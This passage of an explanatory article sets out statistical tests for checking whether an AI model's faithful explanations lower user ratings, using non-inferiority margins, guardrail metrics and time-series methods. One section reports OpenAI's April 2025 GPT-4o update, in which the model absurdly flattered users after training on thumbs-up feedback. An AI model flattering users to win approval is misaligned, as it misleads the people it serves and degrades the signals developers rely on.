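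Standardised effects also depend on who gives the ratings. A drop of 0.2 points is 0.2 standard deviations in a varied group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 1, but 0.4 standard deviations in a more uniform group whose ratings have a standard deviation of 0.5. A small drop in the average can also hide a larger loss for some users, as with the new disclosures in the earlier calculation. The developer can set a second margin for the users most likely to receive a disclosure, such as those who state a preference. The developer should identify this group from the users' messages, because selecting responses that contain a disclosure would leave no comparable responses from the old version.

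### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, and withdrew it within days, although users had liked it in tests. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a training reward based on users' thumbs up and thumbs down. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward that had limited sycophancy.

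Automated evaluations of the model looked good, and the small group of users who tried it in A/B tests, which compare versions on live users, seemed to like it. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), reports that OpenAI called this version HH internally. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred its responses and were more likely to return daily.

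Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off. OpenAI says the testers were more concerned about tone and style and did not explicitly flag sycophancy. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. According to both accounts, OpenAI had no sycophancy test in its launch process and launched the model because of the positive user data.

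The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users complained that ChatGPT was flattering them absurdly. It told one person, who had asked as a joke, that a "soggy cereal cafe" had potential as a business. By Sunday OpenAI had concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the model's standing instructions. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. That version had the problem too, since chief executive Sam Altman had said that the last couple of updates were too sycophantic.

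OpenAI promised to treat problems in areas such as deception and personality as reasons to block a launch, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process, give more weight to hands-on testing, improve its A/B tests, and let some users opt in to try models early. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company admitted it had focused too much on short-term feedback and said it would give long-term satisfaction more weight.

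It is unclear how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-based reward, because OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment. In A/B tests like these, OpenAI collected data such as thumbs, side-by-side preferences and usage. Whatever caused the sycophancy, good results on these measures did not mean that the assistant had improved.

Ratings can mislead in the other direction too. In August 2025 OpenAI released GPT-5, which validated users less and pushed back against delusional thinking. Outside experts judged it safer than GPT-4o, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, but some users found it colder and felt they had lost a friend. In October the head of ChatGPT told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users, and an accompanying memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5%. A developer who starts requiring faithful explanations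 may face similar pressure, and agreeing on a margin beforehand would make it harder to abandon them when ratings first fall.

### Why designers still need ratings

Ratings are still needed because designers have blind spots too. The AI newsletter Interconnects observed of the GPT-4o episode that relying on testers' impressions also feels risky. Han and colleagues argue that developers should train assistants on signals from users, because annotators follow guidelines that the developer wrote. They trained a model to predict users' heart reactions and compared its predictions with live results for ten versions of Meta's chatbot. The correlation was 0.95, with a rough 95% interval of 0.80 to 0.99, so users' reactions were consistent enough to predict.

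When the researchers trained the chatbot to attract hearts, users gave 28% more of them, but its helpfulness score, which came from a model trained on annotators' choices, fell. The fall could mean that the chatbot had become less useful, or that users valued warmth more than annotators did. The pointless sign-offs support the first reading. Neither hearts nor the helpfulness score can settle the question, but a measure of how much the chatbot helped users with their tasks could.

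Users also helped expose the fault in GPT-4o by complaining publicly about its flattery within days. Their thumbs ratings and daily visits had only shown that they liked the model. The developer should ask users to explain some of their ratings and read a random sample of the responses that scored badly. If users object to hearing that their leaning swayed the recommendation, the developer has to decide whether the resulting drop in ratings is within the margin. If they complain that the assistant lists a dozen trivial influences before mentioning the premium, the designers can fix that.

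## Testing for a drop when users are assigned at random

Once the developer has chosen a main rating and a margin, the cleanest way to compare the two versions is to assign each user to one of them at random. The two groups then differ only by chance. If the version doesn't affect who answers the survey, a difference in ratings too large to be due to chance must come from the version. Each user should keep the same version so that nobody can compare the two.

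Suppose users rate responses from one to five, the old version averages 3.70, and the developer has set the margin at 0.10 points. The developer can then test three things:

- whether the two versions get different ratings at all
- whether any drop is smaller than the margin
- whether the drop is larger than the margin

### Why "not significant" does not mean "no drop"

An ordinary significance test checks only for the existence of a difference. It assumes there is none and calculates the p-value, the probability that chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the observed one. By convention, a difference is *statistically significant* if this probability is below 5%. A higher value may mean that the versions get the same ratings, or that the developer collected too few ratings to tell. *Making 'null effects' informative* notes that no statistical procedure can confirm a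 difference of exactly zero without measuring everyone.

*Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for internal bleeding. The researchers had calculated that they needed 1,800 patients but recruited 100. The trial had only a 5% chance of a significant result, even if one treatment was better by the amount they considered worthwhile. The researchers concluded that the treatments were equally effective, although the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rates of up to 20 percentage points.

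This mistake is common. *Evaluating rural health outcomes* cites a review of 88 medical reports from the 1990s that investigated or claimed equivalence. In 67% of them, the researchers claimed equivalence after an ordinary test found no significant difference, and only 23% used a suitable test with a margin set in advance.

Technology companies do something similar. In *Neutral Is Not Free*, Alcain, Kang and colleagues (2026) at Meta report that most experimentation platforms approve a change meant to leave a metric unchanged if the confidence interval for its effect includes zero. They argue that this rule is too lenient when data are scarce and too strict when they are plentiful. Suppose the standard deviation of ratings is 1.1. With 200 ratings per version, an observed drop of 0.20, twice the margin, has a 95% interval of −0.42 to 0.02, so the new version passes. With 100,000 ratings per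 version, an observed drop of 0.01 has an interval that just excludes zero, so the new version fails even though its ratings have hardly changed.

### The non-inferiority test

A **non-inferiority test** reverses the burden of proof. It assumes that ratings have fallen by at least the margin, and the new version passes only if the data are hard to reconcile with that assumption. If *δ* is the true average rating of the new version minus that of the old, and *M* is the margin, the hypotheses are:

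Null hypothesis: *δ* ≤ −*M*

Alternative hypothesis: *δ* > −*M*

The developer calculates

*z* = (*d* + *M*) / SE, where SE = √(*s*₁²/*n*₁ + *s*₂²/*n*₂)

Here *d* is the observed difference, *s*₁ and *s*₂ are the standard deviations of the two sets of ratings, and *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of ratings. The new version passes if *z* is above 1.96. A version whose true drop equals the margin would pass 2.5% of the time (the *one-sided error*), and one with a larger drop would pass less often.

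The same test is possible with a confidence interval. The new version passes if the whole 95% interval for the difference lies above −*M*. Simulations in *Non-inferiority test for a continuous variable with a flexible margin* confirm that this gives an error rate of about 2.5%. A single interval can therefore address all three questions:

| Question | Assumption to reject | The 95% interval rejects it if it lies |
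|---|---|---|
| Is there any difference? | *δ* = 0 | entirely above or below 0 |
| Is any drop smaller than the margin? | *δ* ≤ −*M* | entirely above −*M* |
| Is the drop larger than the margin? | *δ* ≥ −*M* | entirely below −*M* |

An *equivalence test* also rules out a large difference in the other direction. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) applies one to a replication of a study in which people who had seen organic food made harsher moral judgements. In the replication, the two groups averaged 5.25 and 5.22 on a seven-point scale. This difference was not significant, and the equivalence test ruled out any difference larger than 0.384 points in either direction. A developer who would be happy to see ratings rise needs only the non-inferiority test.

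### How many ratings the test needs

The required number of ratings depends on the margin, how much ratings vary, and the *power*, which is the chance that a version with an acceptable true effect passes. If the true difference is zero, each version needs

*n* = 2*σ*²(*z*₁ + *z*₂)² / *M*²

where *σ* is the standard deviation, *z*₁ is 1.9600 for a one-sided error of 2.5%, and *z*₂ is 1.2816 for 90% power. With a standard deviation of 1.1 and a margin of 0.10, this gives

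*n* = 2 × 1.1² × (1.9600 + 1.2816)² / 0.10² = 2,543

Halving the margin would quadruple this number to about 10,170. An equivalence test with a margin of 0.10 in both directions would need 3,145 ratings per version.

Assuming no true difference is optimistic if the developer expects candid explanations to lower ratings. With 2,543 ratings per version, candid explanations would pass the test only 74% of the time if the true drop were 0.02, and only 37% of the time if it were 0.05, although both drops are well within the margin. To plan for a small drop, the developer subtracts it from *M* in the formula. Reaching 90% power then takes about 3,970 ratings per version for a true drop of 0.02, and about 10,170 for a true drop of 0.05.

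The formula also assumes that every rating is independent, but one user may rate several responses, and generous raters tend to stay generous. If each user gives *m* ratings and any two of them have a correlation of *ρ*, the developer must multiply the required number by the *design effect*:

1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*

With four ratings per user and a correlation of 0.3, the design effect is 1.9, so each version needs about 4,832 ratings from 1,208 users. Collecting more ratings per user has diminishing returns. With ten ratings per user, the developer would still need 941 users and about 9,410 ratings per version.

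Ignoring the correlation makes the test too easy to pass. In this example, the true standard error is √1.9, or 1.38, times what the simple formula gives. A version whose true drop equals the margin would pass 7.8% of the time instead of 2.5%. The simplest solution is to average each user's ratings and analyse one number per user. The developer can also use a *mixed model*, which estimates how generous each user is, or a standard error that allows for groups of related ratings. *Beyond Point Estimates* (2026) develops a non-inferiority test for related data like this to compare two prediction models.

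### Reading four results

The table gives four possible results with a margin of 0.10, a standard deviation of 1.1 and independent ratings:

| Ratings per version | Observed change | 95% interval | Significant drop? | Shown to be within the margin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,543 | −0.03 | −0.090 to 0.030 | No | Yes |
| 2,543 | −0.06 | −0.1205 to 0.0005 | No | No |
| 2,543 | −0.08 | −0.140 to −0.020 | Yes | No |
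| 20,000 | −0.04 | −0.062 to −0.018 | Yes | Yes |

An observed drop of 0.03 passes. Ratings may have fallen slightly, but probably by less than 0.09.

An observed drop of 0.06 is not significant, but it has not been shown to be within the margin either. The platforms that Alcain and colleagues describe would approve this version because the interval includes zero. But the interval also includes a drop of 0.12, so the developer doesn't know yet whether the drop is within the margin. *Suitability Filter* (Pouget, Yaghini and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that allows for this uncertainty. It tests whether a model's accuracy on new data has fallen by more than a margin, and its only two verdicts are "suitable" and "inconclusive".

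An observed drop of 0.08 is statistically significant, so ratings very probably fell, but the true drop could be anywhere from 0.02 to 0.14. If the estimate stayed at 0.08, the developer would need about 23,200 ratings per version to show that the drop was within the margin. With 2,543 ratings per version, the developer could show that the drop exceeds the margin only if the observed drop were larger than 0.16.

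With 20,000 ratings per version, an observed drop of 0.04 is both statistically significant and within the margin. The two findings are compatible because ratings very probably fell, but by less than the developer had agreed to accept. Axelsson (2025), in *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions*, explains such results by distinguishing statistical from practical significance.

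A pass can still be misleading if some of the new group don't receive the new explanations, because the two groups' ratings then become more alike. Suppose the new explanations lower ratings by 0.15, but a technical fault gives two-thirds of the new group the old ones. The average drop is then only 0.05, and with 2,543 ratings per version the chance of passing rises from almost nothing to 37%. The faithfulness checks should therefore cover the explanations that the new group actually received. If there is a fault, it is better to fix it and rerun the experiment than to drop the users who received the wrong version, because they may differ from the others.

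The rating may also fail to detect a real drop in helpfulness, which *Using Noninferiority Tests to Evaluate Telemedicine and E-Health Services* calls a lack of *assay sensitivity*. The scores for single responses in Sharma's study may have had this problem. The developer could check by giving a small third group answers with no explanations, which Kim's participants rated much lower. If ratings do not fall in that group either, a pass for the new version is weak evidence that its helpfulness has not dropped.

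Axelsson also warns that small accepted losses can add up. If five successive launches each lower ratings by 0.04, each loss is within the margin, but the total loss is 0.20. The developer should therefore occasionally compare the current version with a much older one.

### The probability that the drop is acceptable

If a result fails the non-inferiority test, the developer may still want to know how likely it is that the drop is acceptable. *Bayesian* analysis combines the data with prior beliefs to give a probability for each possible size of effect, known as the *posterior distribution*. If the developer starts by treating every size as equally likely, then for the four results in the table, the probability that the drop is less than 0.10 is about 99%, 90%, 74% and nearly 100% respectively.

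A **region of practical equivalence** is a range of effects that the analyst treats as no effect. Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues (2026) used one in *Quality Without Usefulness* to study whether written explanations helped readers judge forecasts of a household's electricity use. The readers, language models standing in for people, had to say how large a forecast's error was. The researchers compared the odds of a correct judgement with and without extra information. They treated any odds ratio between 0.84 and 1.20 as no effect, and concluded that there was no effect only if at least 95% of the posterior distribution fell within that range.

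Accuracy was 39.2% when the models received an explanation and supporting data, and 35.8% when they received neither. The estimated odds ratio was 1.25, with a 95% range of 0.69 to 2.18, and only 34.8% of the posterior distribution fell inside the region. Lukassen and colleagues conclude that explanations did not improve accuracy, but this experiment alone does not rule out a worthwhile improvement or some harm.

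The developer's region could include every change above −0.10, since a rise in ratings is welcome. Requiring a 95% probability that the change is in this region would then be less strict than the non-inferiority test. With 2,543 ratings per version and an observed drop of 0.045, there is a 96% probability that the true drop is within the margin, but the lower limit of the confidence interval is −0.105, so the change fails the non-inferiority test. With a flat prior, requiring a 97.5% probability makes the two methods agree.

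Alcain and colleagues object that a probability does not reflect how bad a harmful change might be. They propose calculating the average loss over all possible effects, counting any improvement as zero:

expected loss = *s* × *φ*(*d*/*s*) − *d* × *Φ*(−*d*/*s*)

In this formula, *d* is the observed change, *s* is its standard error, *φ* is the height of the standard normal curve at a given point, and *Φ* is the area under the curve to the left of that point. For an observed drop of 0.03, the expected loss is 0.033 points with 2,543 ratings per version and 0.061 with 200. Passing is therefore harder with fewer ratings, which removes the flaw in the rule based on zero.

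Expected loss was tested on 17 past decisions by expert reviewers, 14 to launch and 3 to block. When the threshold for each decision was set using only the other decisions, expected loss matched all 14 launches and 2 of the 3 blocks. The simple probability that the metric had fallen did equally well, and agreement with reviewers doesn't prove that either method detects harm. The main appeal of expected loss is that the developer can weigh it directly against a gain in faithfulness.

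### Five-point scores

The calculations so far treat the step from 1 to 2 as equal to the step from 4 to 5. Users may not use the scale that way, and an average can conceal a change in the pattern of ratings. Suppose some users value candid explanations and others resent them:

| | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old version | 5% | 10% | 20% | 40% | 25% | 3.70 |
| New version | 12% | 8% | 14% | 30% | 36% | 3.70 |

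With 2,543 ratings per version, the 95% interval for the difference in averages is about −0.07 to 0.07, so the new version passes even though the share of users who gave the lowest rating has more than doubled.

A **cumulative logit model** uses only the order of the ratings. Lukassen and colleagues fitted one to the confidence scores in their study. For a rating *Y* and each cut-off *k* from 1 to 4, the model is

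ln[P(*Y* ≤ *k*) / P(*Y* > *k*)] = *θₖ* − *βx* − *u*

Here *x* is 1 for the new version and 0 for the old, and *θₖ* sets how common ratings up to *k* are. The term *u* accounts for repeated ratings from the same user. The new version multiplies the odds of a rating above any cut-off by *e* to the power *β*. For the old version's ratings in the table, and without *u*, a *β* of −0.167 multiplies those odds by 0.85 and lowers the average rating by 0.10. The developer could therefore restate the margin as an odds ratio of 0.85.

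The same odds ratio can produce different drops in the average. If 80% of ratings were 5 and the average was 4.72, an odds ratio of 0.85 would lower the average by only 0.04, because there are fewer low ratings for the change to affect. A developer who compares average drops between easy and hard questions might wrongly conclude that users react less strongly on easy ones.

The model assumes that the odds ratio is the same at every cut-off, but the example in the table violates this assumption. The odds of a rating above 1 fall to 0.39 times their old value, while the odds of a 5 rise to 1.69 times. A single *β* would hide these opposite changes, so the developer should estimate the odds ratio separately at each cut-off. With thousands of ratings, the average is still a reasonable main measure, but the developer should always report the full distribution beside it.

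### Repeated looks and repeated attempts

Developers usually watch results as they arrive, and checking repeatedly raises the risk of a false positive. If both versions get the same ratings and the developer runs an ordinary test at the 5% level after each tenth of the data, the chance of at least one significant difference is about 19%. Stopping as soon as the new version passes a non-inferiority test similarly raises the chance of wrongly concluding that it is not unacceptably worse.

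A *group sequential test* avoids this by fixing a schedule of looks and dividing the permitted error among them. One common version, with five evenly spaced looks, requires *z* to exceed 4.56 at the first look, 3.23 at the second, 2.63 at the third, 2.28 at the fourth and 2.04 at the last. An early result must be extreme to stop the experiment, but the final threshold is barely stricter than the usual 1.96. *Always-valid* methods let the developer look at any time, but they need more data to detect the same effect. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) reports that Spotify analyses its data in batches and almost exclusively uses group sequential tests, because they have more power.

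The developer could use a sequential test to stop early if the drop in ratings is clearly large, but wait for the planned sample before testing whether a drop is within the margin. Anyone who collects more ratings after an inconclusive result, such as the observed drop of 0.06, should count the first analysis as one of the interim looks at the data.

Trying several versions of the requirement creates a similar problem. If the developer writes 20 wordings, each with a true drop equal to the margin, and tests each one on different users, the chance that at least one passes is about 40%. Alcain and colleagues call this the "safe" winner's curse, because teams keep revising a change until it passes by luck. The simplest protection is to test the wording that passed again on new users.

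### Several measures at once

The developer may want to protect several measures, such as rated helpfulness, retention and task benefit. Schultzberg, Ankargren and Frånberg (2024), in *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics*, describe how Spotify combines such results. The company launches a change only if it meets all four conditions:

1. At least one *success metric*, which the change should improve, is significantly better.
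2. Every *guardrail metric*, which the change should not harm by more than a margin, passes a non-inferiority test.
3. No metric under watch is significantly worse.
4. No check on the quality of the experiment fails.

For the requirement, faithfulness would be a success metric and rated helpfulness would be a guardrail. One of the quality checks is whether the groups have the expected sizes. If a split that was meant to be even puts 5,000 users in one group and 5,400 in the other, chance is a very unlikely explanation (p = 0.0001), and the developer should find the fault before trusting any ratings.

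A change is more likely to look good by luck when it is tested on several success metrics, so Spotify divides the permitted error rate among them. Guardrails don't need this correction, because the change must pass them all. If one guardrail has really fallen by more than its margin, the change will pass that guardrail's test at most 2.5% of the time, so it can't launch more often than that, however many other guardrails there are. In Schultzberg's example, an experiment has two success metrics and ten guardrails. With a 5% error rate, the correct p-value threshold for each success metric is 0.025, which is 5% divided by two. Dividing by all 12 metrics would make the threshold about 0.004, which is stricter than necessary.

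A harmless change may fail a guardrail by chance. If ten independent guardrails each have 80% power, a change that harms none of them passes all ten 0.8¹⁰, or 11%, of the time. To keep the chance of wrongly rejecting a good change at *β* or less, Schultzberg and colleagues design each test for a miss rate of *β*/(*G* + 1), where *G* is the number of guardrails and the extra 1 covers the success metrics. With three guardrails and *β* = 10%, each test needs 97.5% power. This raises the number of ratings needed per version from 2,543 to 3,719, and the other conditions in Spotify's rule raise it further.

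The condition that nothing may be significantly worse can conflict with a margin. With 20,000 ratings per version, an observed drop of 0.04 is within the margin but clearly significant, so Spotify's rule would block the launch. A developer who has agreed to accept a small loss in return for faithfulness should not apply that condition strictly to ratings. One alternative is to have people review such cases. *AgentX* (2026) describes an automated system for improving recommendations in which people review changes that breach a guardrail.

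### Adjusting for earlier ratings

Much of the variation in ratings comes from stable differences between users, which have nothing to do with the new version. If the developer has ratings from before the experiment, it can remove some of this variation:

adjusted rating = *Y* − *γ*(*X* − *X̄*)

Here *Y* is the user's average rating during the experiment, *X* is the user's average beforehand and *X̄* is the average of *X* across all users. The slope *γ* measures how strongly later ratings follow earlier ones. If a user's *X* is half a point above *X̄* and *γ* is 0.6, the developer subtracts 0.3 from that user's *Y*. The adjustment makes the result more precise, and it does not bias the comparison because random assignment makes the two groups' earlier averages similar. A widely used version of this adjustment is called CUPED.

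If the correlation between *X* and *Y* is *r*, the adjustment multiplies the required number of users by 1 − *r*². In the example with four ratings per user, suppose each user had also given four ratings beforehand, with a correlation of 0.3 between any two of the eight. The correlation between the two averages would then be 0.63, and the number of users needed per version would fall by 40%, from 1,208 to about 730.

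Adjusting for earlier ratings usually saves less in practice, because new users have none and people's tastes change. Schultzberg analysed 1,296 Spotify experiments with and without adjustment for earlier data, and 23.1% of comparisons met the launch conditions with it, compared with 21.5% without. That share depends on much besides precision, so the difference is only a rough guide to the benefit.

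Any adjustment to the ratings must use only data from before the experiment. Someone who receives a candid explanation on Monday may rate everything lower for the rest of the week, so adjusting Friday's ratings for Monday's would remove part of the drop the developer is trying to measure.

### A drop hidden in the average

An unchanged average can also hide a loss for one group of users. Suppose 20% of users state a preference, as the health-plan user did, and their ratings fall by 0.40 because the explanations now include the preference's influence on the answer. The other 80% rate the new version 0.10 higher because its explanations contain fewer contradictions. The average does not change, so the new version will probably pass. If the other users' ratings do not change, the average falls by 0.08, which is still within the margin.

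*Bias-Aware Guardrail Selection Under Network Interference* (Kim, Byun and Jang, 2026) demonstrates the danger with a simulation based on New York ride-hailing trips. A platform had to choose which areas would get driver incentives. Incentives that increased total trips could draw drivers away from the areas where riders already waited longest. When the platform relied on its best estimate of the effect on those areas, 16% of its choices harmed them by more than the permitted amount. Requiring a cautious lower limit for the effect to stay within that amount reduced this to 0.06%, but the platform then found no acceptable option about a quarter of the time and made no change.

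For the requirement, the separate margin for users who state a preference plays this role. With 2,543 ratings per version, about 509 would come from these users, and an observed drop of 0.40 would have an interval of −0.54 to −0.26, which is ample evidence of harm. Ruling out such harm takes far more data. A margin of 0.10 for this group would require 2,543 ratings from its members, or about 12,700 per version overall. Doubling the group's margin to 0.20 would reduce the total to about 3,180, but the developer would have to accept a drop twice as large for these users.

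The same applies to types of question. Ratings could hold steady for factual questions but fall for recommendations, where personal preferences have more influence. The developer should choose the groups before seeing the results and define them by each conversation's first message, which the version cannot have affected. Among 20 groups with no real change, the chance that at least one shows a significant drop is again about 40%, so a drop found only in a later search needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

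## Detecting a drop when everyone received the change

Developers often release a change to every user at once. This leaves no randomly chosen group on the old version, so a developer who wants to know whether the requirement lowered ratings can only compare ratings from before and after the release. If the average fell from 4.10 in the month before to 4.00 in the month after, the 0.10 drop includes the effect of everything else that changed between the two months.

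### What else may have changed

A change often ships at about the same time as others, as happened in the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew. In spring 2026, three changes made Anthropic's coding assistant, Claude Code, worse. The company lowered the default amount of reasoning on 4 March, introduced a bug on 26 March that kept deleting earlier reasoning, and added an instruction on 16 April to keep most final responses to 100 words. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, each change affected different users on a different schedule, so together they looked like a broad, inconsistent decline. At first the company could hardly distinguish the complaints from normal variation in feedback. The length instruction had passed several weeks of internal testing, but a broader evaluation later showed a 3% drop.

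Publicity can also change ratings. Nolan reported the complaints in *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Fortune, 14 April 2026). By then Anthropic had fixed the first two problems and had not yet introduced the third, but some readers may have rated Claude lower because they now expected it to be worse.

The mix of users and questions changes with the season. An assistant probably gets more questions about health plans in the autumn, for example, when many Americans choose health insurance. Measures of an assistant's behaviour also drift while the model stays the same. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) tracked 20 kinds of misbehaviour across releases of OpenAI's GPT-5 models. Rates typically varied more while one model was in use than between one model and the next, although changes to the models' standing instructions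 may account for some of this.

Finally, users get used to a change. Sadeghi, Gupta and colleagues (2021), in *Novelty and Primacy*, distinguish *novelty*, in which interest in a new technology fades, from *primacy*, in which engagement grows as people adopt it. Users might be startled at first to read that their own leaning swayed a recommendation. The first month's ratings would not show whether they would later ignore the disclosure or come to value it.

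### Users who leave

Suppose 800 of 1,000 users rate the assistant 4.5 and the other 200 rate it 2.5, for an average of 4.10. If half of the unhappy users leave, the average rises to 4.28, though nobody is happier. If everyone who stayed also rated the assistant 0.15 lower, the average would still be 4.13. The developer would then report a small improvement, even though the requirement had driven away 100 users and made the rest less satisfied.

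The developer can catch this mistake by following the same users over time. The 900 who stayed had an average of 4.28 before the release, so their later average of 4.13 is a drop of 0.15. The developer should also report how many people left, how they had rated the assistant, and how many users leave in a normal month.

### Interrupted time series

An **interrupted time series** uses many measurements before and after the release instead of one average for each period. The earlier measurements show where ratings were heading, and the analyst compares the later ones with that projection. The usual model is

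*Yₜ* = *β*₀ + *β*₁*t* + *β*₂*Dₜ* + *β*₃(*t* − *T*)*Dₜ* + *εₜ*

Here *Yₜ* is the average rating in week *t*, *T* is the week of the release, and *Dₜ* is 0 before the release and 1 from then on. The coefficient *β*₁ is the slope before the release, *β*₂ is the jump at the release, and *β*₃ is the change in slope afterwards. The last term, *εₜ*, is the variation the model does not explain.

Suppose ratings start at 4.00 and rise by 0.01 a week for 20 weeks because of steady improvements elsewhere. The requirement then lowers them by 0.10, after which they rise at the old rate. Comparing the average rating for the 20 weeks before the release with the average for the 20 weeks after shows a gain of 0.10. A time-series analysis finds the 0.10 drop because it compares the 4.10 that users gave in the first week after the release with the 4.20 that the earlier trend predicted.

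If users get used to candid explanations, *β*₃ will be positive. The effect *k* weeks after the release is *β*₂ + *β*₃*k*. With a jump of −0.10 and a change of slope of 0.005 a week, the drop halves after 10 weeks and disappears after 20. The developer should therefore decide in advance which week's effect to compare with the margin.

Successive days or weeks are not independent. An outage or a news story affects ratings for several days, and many of the same people rate the assistant on each of them. Analysts often assume that each day's unexplained variation carries over a share *ρ* of the previous day's. The average of a long series is then about as precise as if the number of independent days were smaller by a factor of

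(1 + *ρ*) / (1 − *ρ*)

With *ρ* = 0.5, the factor is 3, and 60 days carry about as much information as 20 independent ones.

Ignoring this correlation makes confidence intervals too narrow, and correcting for it is difficult. In *Evaluation of statistical methods used in the analysis of interrupted time series*, Turner, Forbes and colleagues (2021) simulated 800 scenarios. Every method estimated the jump correctly on average, but most gave intervals that were too narrow because they underestimated *ρ*. They also reanalysed 34 months of infection rates at a hospital that had started cleaning rooms with bleach. The p-value for the jump ranged from 0.002 to 0.095, depending on the method.

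Turner and colleagues recommend ordinary regression for series with fewer than 12 points and restricted maximum likelihood for longer ones. They advise against relying on the Durbin-Watson test, the usual check for correlation, unless the series is long. With 48 points and a *ρ* of 0.2, the test detected the correlation only 7% of the time.

The number of time points needed depends on the size of the jump. Beard, Brown and Shahab (2025), in *Sample size requirements to evaluate policies in addiction research*, calculated power by simulation for a *ρ* of 0.5 and a change halfway through the series. The last column applies their results to ratings whose random variation from one time point to the next has a standard deviation of 0.05:

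| Time points | Jump detected with 80% power, in standard deviations | The same jump in rating points |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 1.8 | 0.090 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 0.075 |
| 100 | 1.2 | 0.060 |
| 160 | 0.9 | 0.045 |

These figures assume that ratings had no trend to estimate. In a long series, estimating a trend roughly doubles the standard error of the jump. With 100 points, the smallest detectable jump would then be about 0.12 instead of 0.06, which is too large for a margin of 0.10.

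Linden (2025), in *A Comprehensive Simulation Study to Evaluate the Effect Size and Study Length*, advises caution with fewer than 20 points in total. *The performance of interrupted time series designs*, a study of learning losses during school closures, concludes that a few points can be enough, but that the method performs poorly with several interventions or with effects that do not follow a straight line. A frequently updated assistant is likely to present both problems. Daily averages give more points than weekly ones over the same period, but neighbouring days are usually more strongly correlated than neighbouring weeks, and the model must allow for differences between weekdays and weekends.

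### Difference-in-differences

A time series cannot separate the effect of the requirement from that of another update released on the same day. A comparison group that received the other update but not the requirement can help. For example, business customers may receive some changes a month later than everyone else. The **difference-in-differences** method subtracts the change in the comparison group's ratings from the change among users who received the requirement.

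Suppose ratings fall from 4.20 to 4.08 among the changed users and from 4.18 to 4.13 among the unchanged users. The estimated effect is

(4.08 − 4.20) − (4.13 − 4.18) = −0.12 − (−0.05) = −0.07

Using the plain comparison, the developer would have attributed the whole drop of 0.12 to the requirement. However, the estimate combines four averages, each with its own error. With 2,543 independent ratings in each average and a standard deviation of 1.1, the 95% interval runs from about −0.16 to 0.02. The developer could conclude neither that ratings fell nor that any drop was within a margin of 0.10.

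The method relies on the **parallel-trends assumption**, that without the requirement both groups' ratings would have changed by the same amount. The ratings may start at different levels, but the gap between them must not already be changing. If the changed users' ratings had already been falling by 0.02 a month relative to the others', and the two measurements were three months apart, that trend would explain 0.06 of the 0.07.

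Nobody can observe what would have happened without the requirement, but the developer can check whether the groups had parallel trends before the release. It can repeat the calculation as if the release had happened three months earlier, which should give roughly zero. *What's Trending in Difference-in-Differences?* (2022) explains that even a result near zero doesn't guarantee that the trends would have stayed parallel. These tests also often have too little power to detect a difference in trends large enough to matter.

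*Beyond the Illusion of Power* (2026) measures this problem with simulated data in which the change had no effect but the groups drifted apart by 0.10 standard deviations per period. Without a check on earlier trends, the analysis found a false effect 71.7% of the time. Among data sets that passed the check, it still found one 24.9% of the time, compared with the intended 5%.

A stricter approach uses the logic of a non-inferiority test. *Testing for equivalence of pre-trends in Difference-in-Differences estimation* (2023) proposes requiring evidence that the earlier difference in trends was negligible, rather than just a failure to detect one. The developer would have to set a limit for the drift and show that the whole confidence interval lies within it. In the example, a drift of 0.02 a month would clearly be too much.

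### Watching for a later drop

The methods so far require a known release date, but ratings may also fall months later, perhaps because another update interacts badly with the requirement. *Change-point detection* tests for a change at an unknown time. Like the sequential tests used in randomised experiments, it accounts for repeated checks of the data, but the monitoring has no planned end.

The simplest tool is a *control chart*, which plots each day's average and raises an alarm when one falls far below its usual level, often by three standard deviations. This catches sudden collapses but is slow to notice a small, lasting drop. A **CUSUM** chart, short for cumulative sum, adds up small shortfalls:

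*Sₜ* = max(0, *Sₜ*₋₁ + (*m* − *xₜ*)/*s* − ½)

Here *xₜ* is the day's average rating, *m* is the usual average and *s* is the standard deviation of the daily averages. A daily average equal to *m* lowers the sum by a half, though never below zero, and one that is a standard deviation below *m* raises it by a half. The chart raises an alarm when the sum passes a threshold *h*.

A lower threshold detects drops sooner but raises more false alarms. For independent, normally distributed daily averages, standard calculations give these average times in days:

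| Rule | Time to a false alarm | Time to detect a drop of 1 standard deviation | Time to detect a drop of 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One day 3 standard deviations low | 741 | 44 | 161 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 4 | 336 | 8 | 27 |
| CUSUM, *h* = 5 | 930 | 10 | 38 |

If daily averages have a standard deviation of 0.05, the CUSUM with a threshold of 5 would take about ten days to detect a lasting drop of 0.05 points. Correlation between days would make false alarms more frequent than in the table, so the developer should test the threshold on past ratings. In an example from *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021), a CUSUM took 60 observations to detect a change at observation 500. A more sensitive setting would have raised a false alarm at observation 112.

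A fault that affects few users may not show up on a chart of the overall average rating. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes a fault that began on 5 August 2025 and sent about 0.8% of requests for one model to the wrong servers. A routine change on 29 August raised that share to 16% in the worst hour. If every affected response had lost a full rating point, the average would have fallen by 0.008 at first, too little to detect on any practical chart, and by 0.16 in the worst hour.

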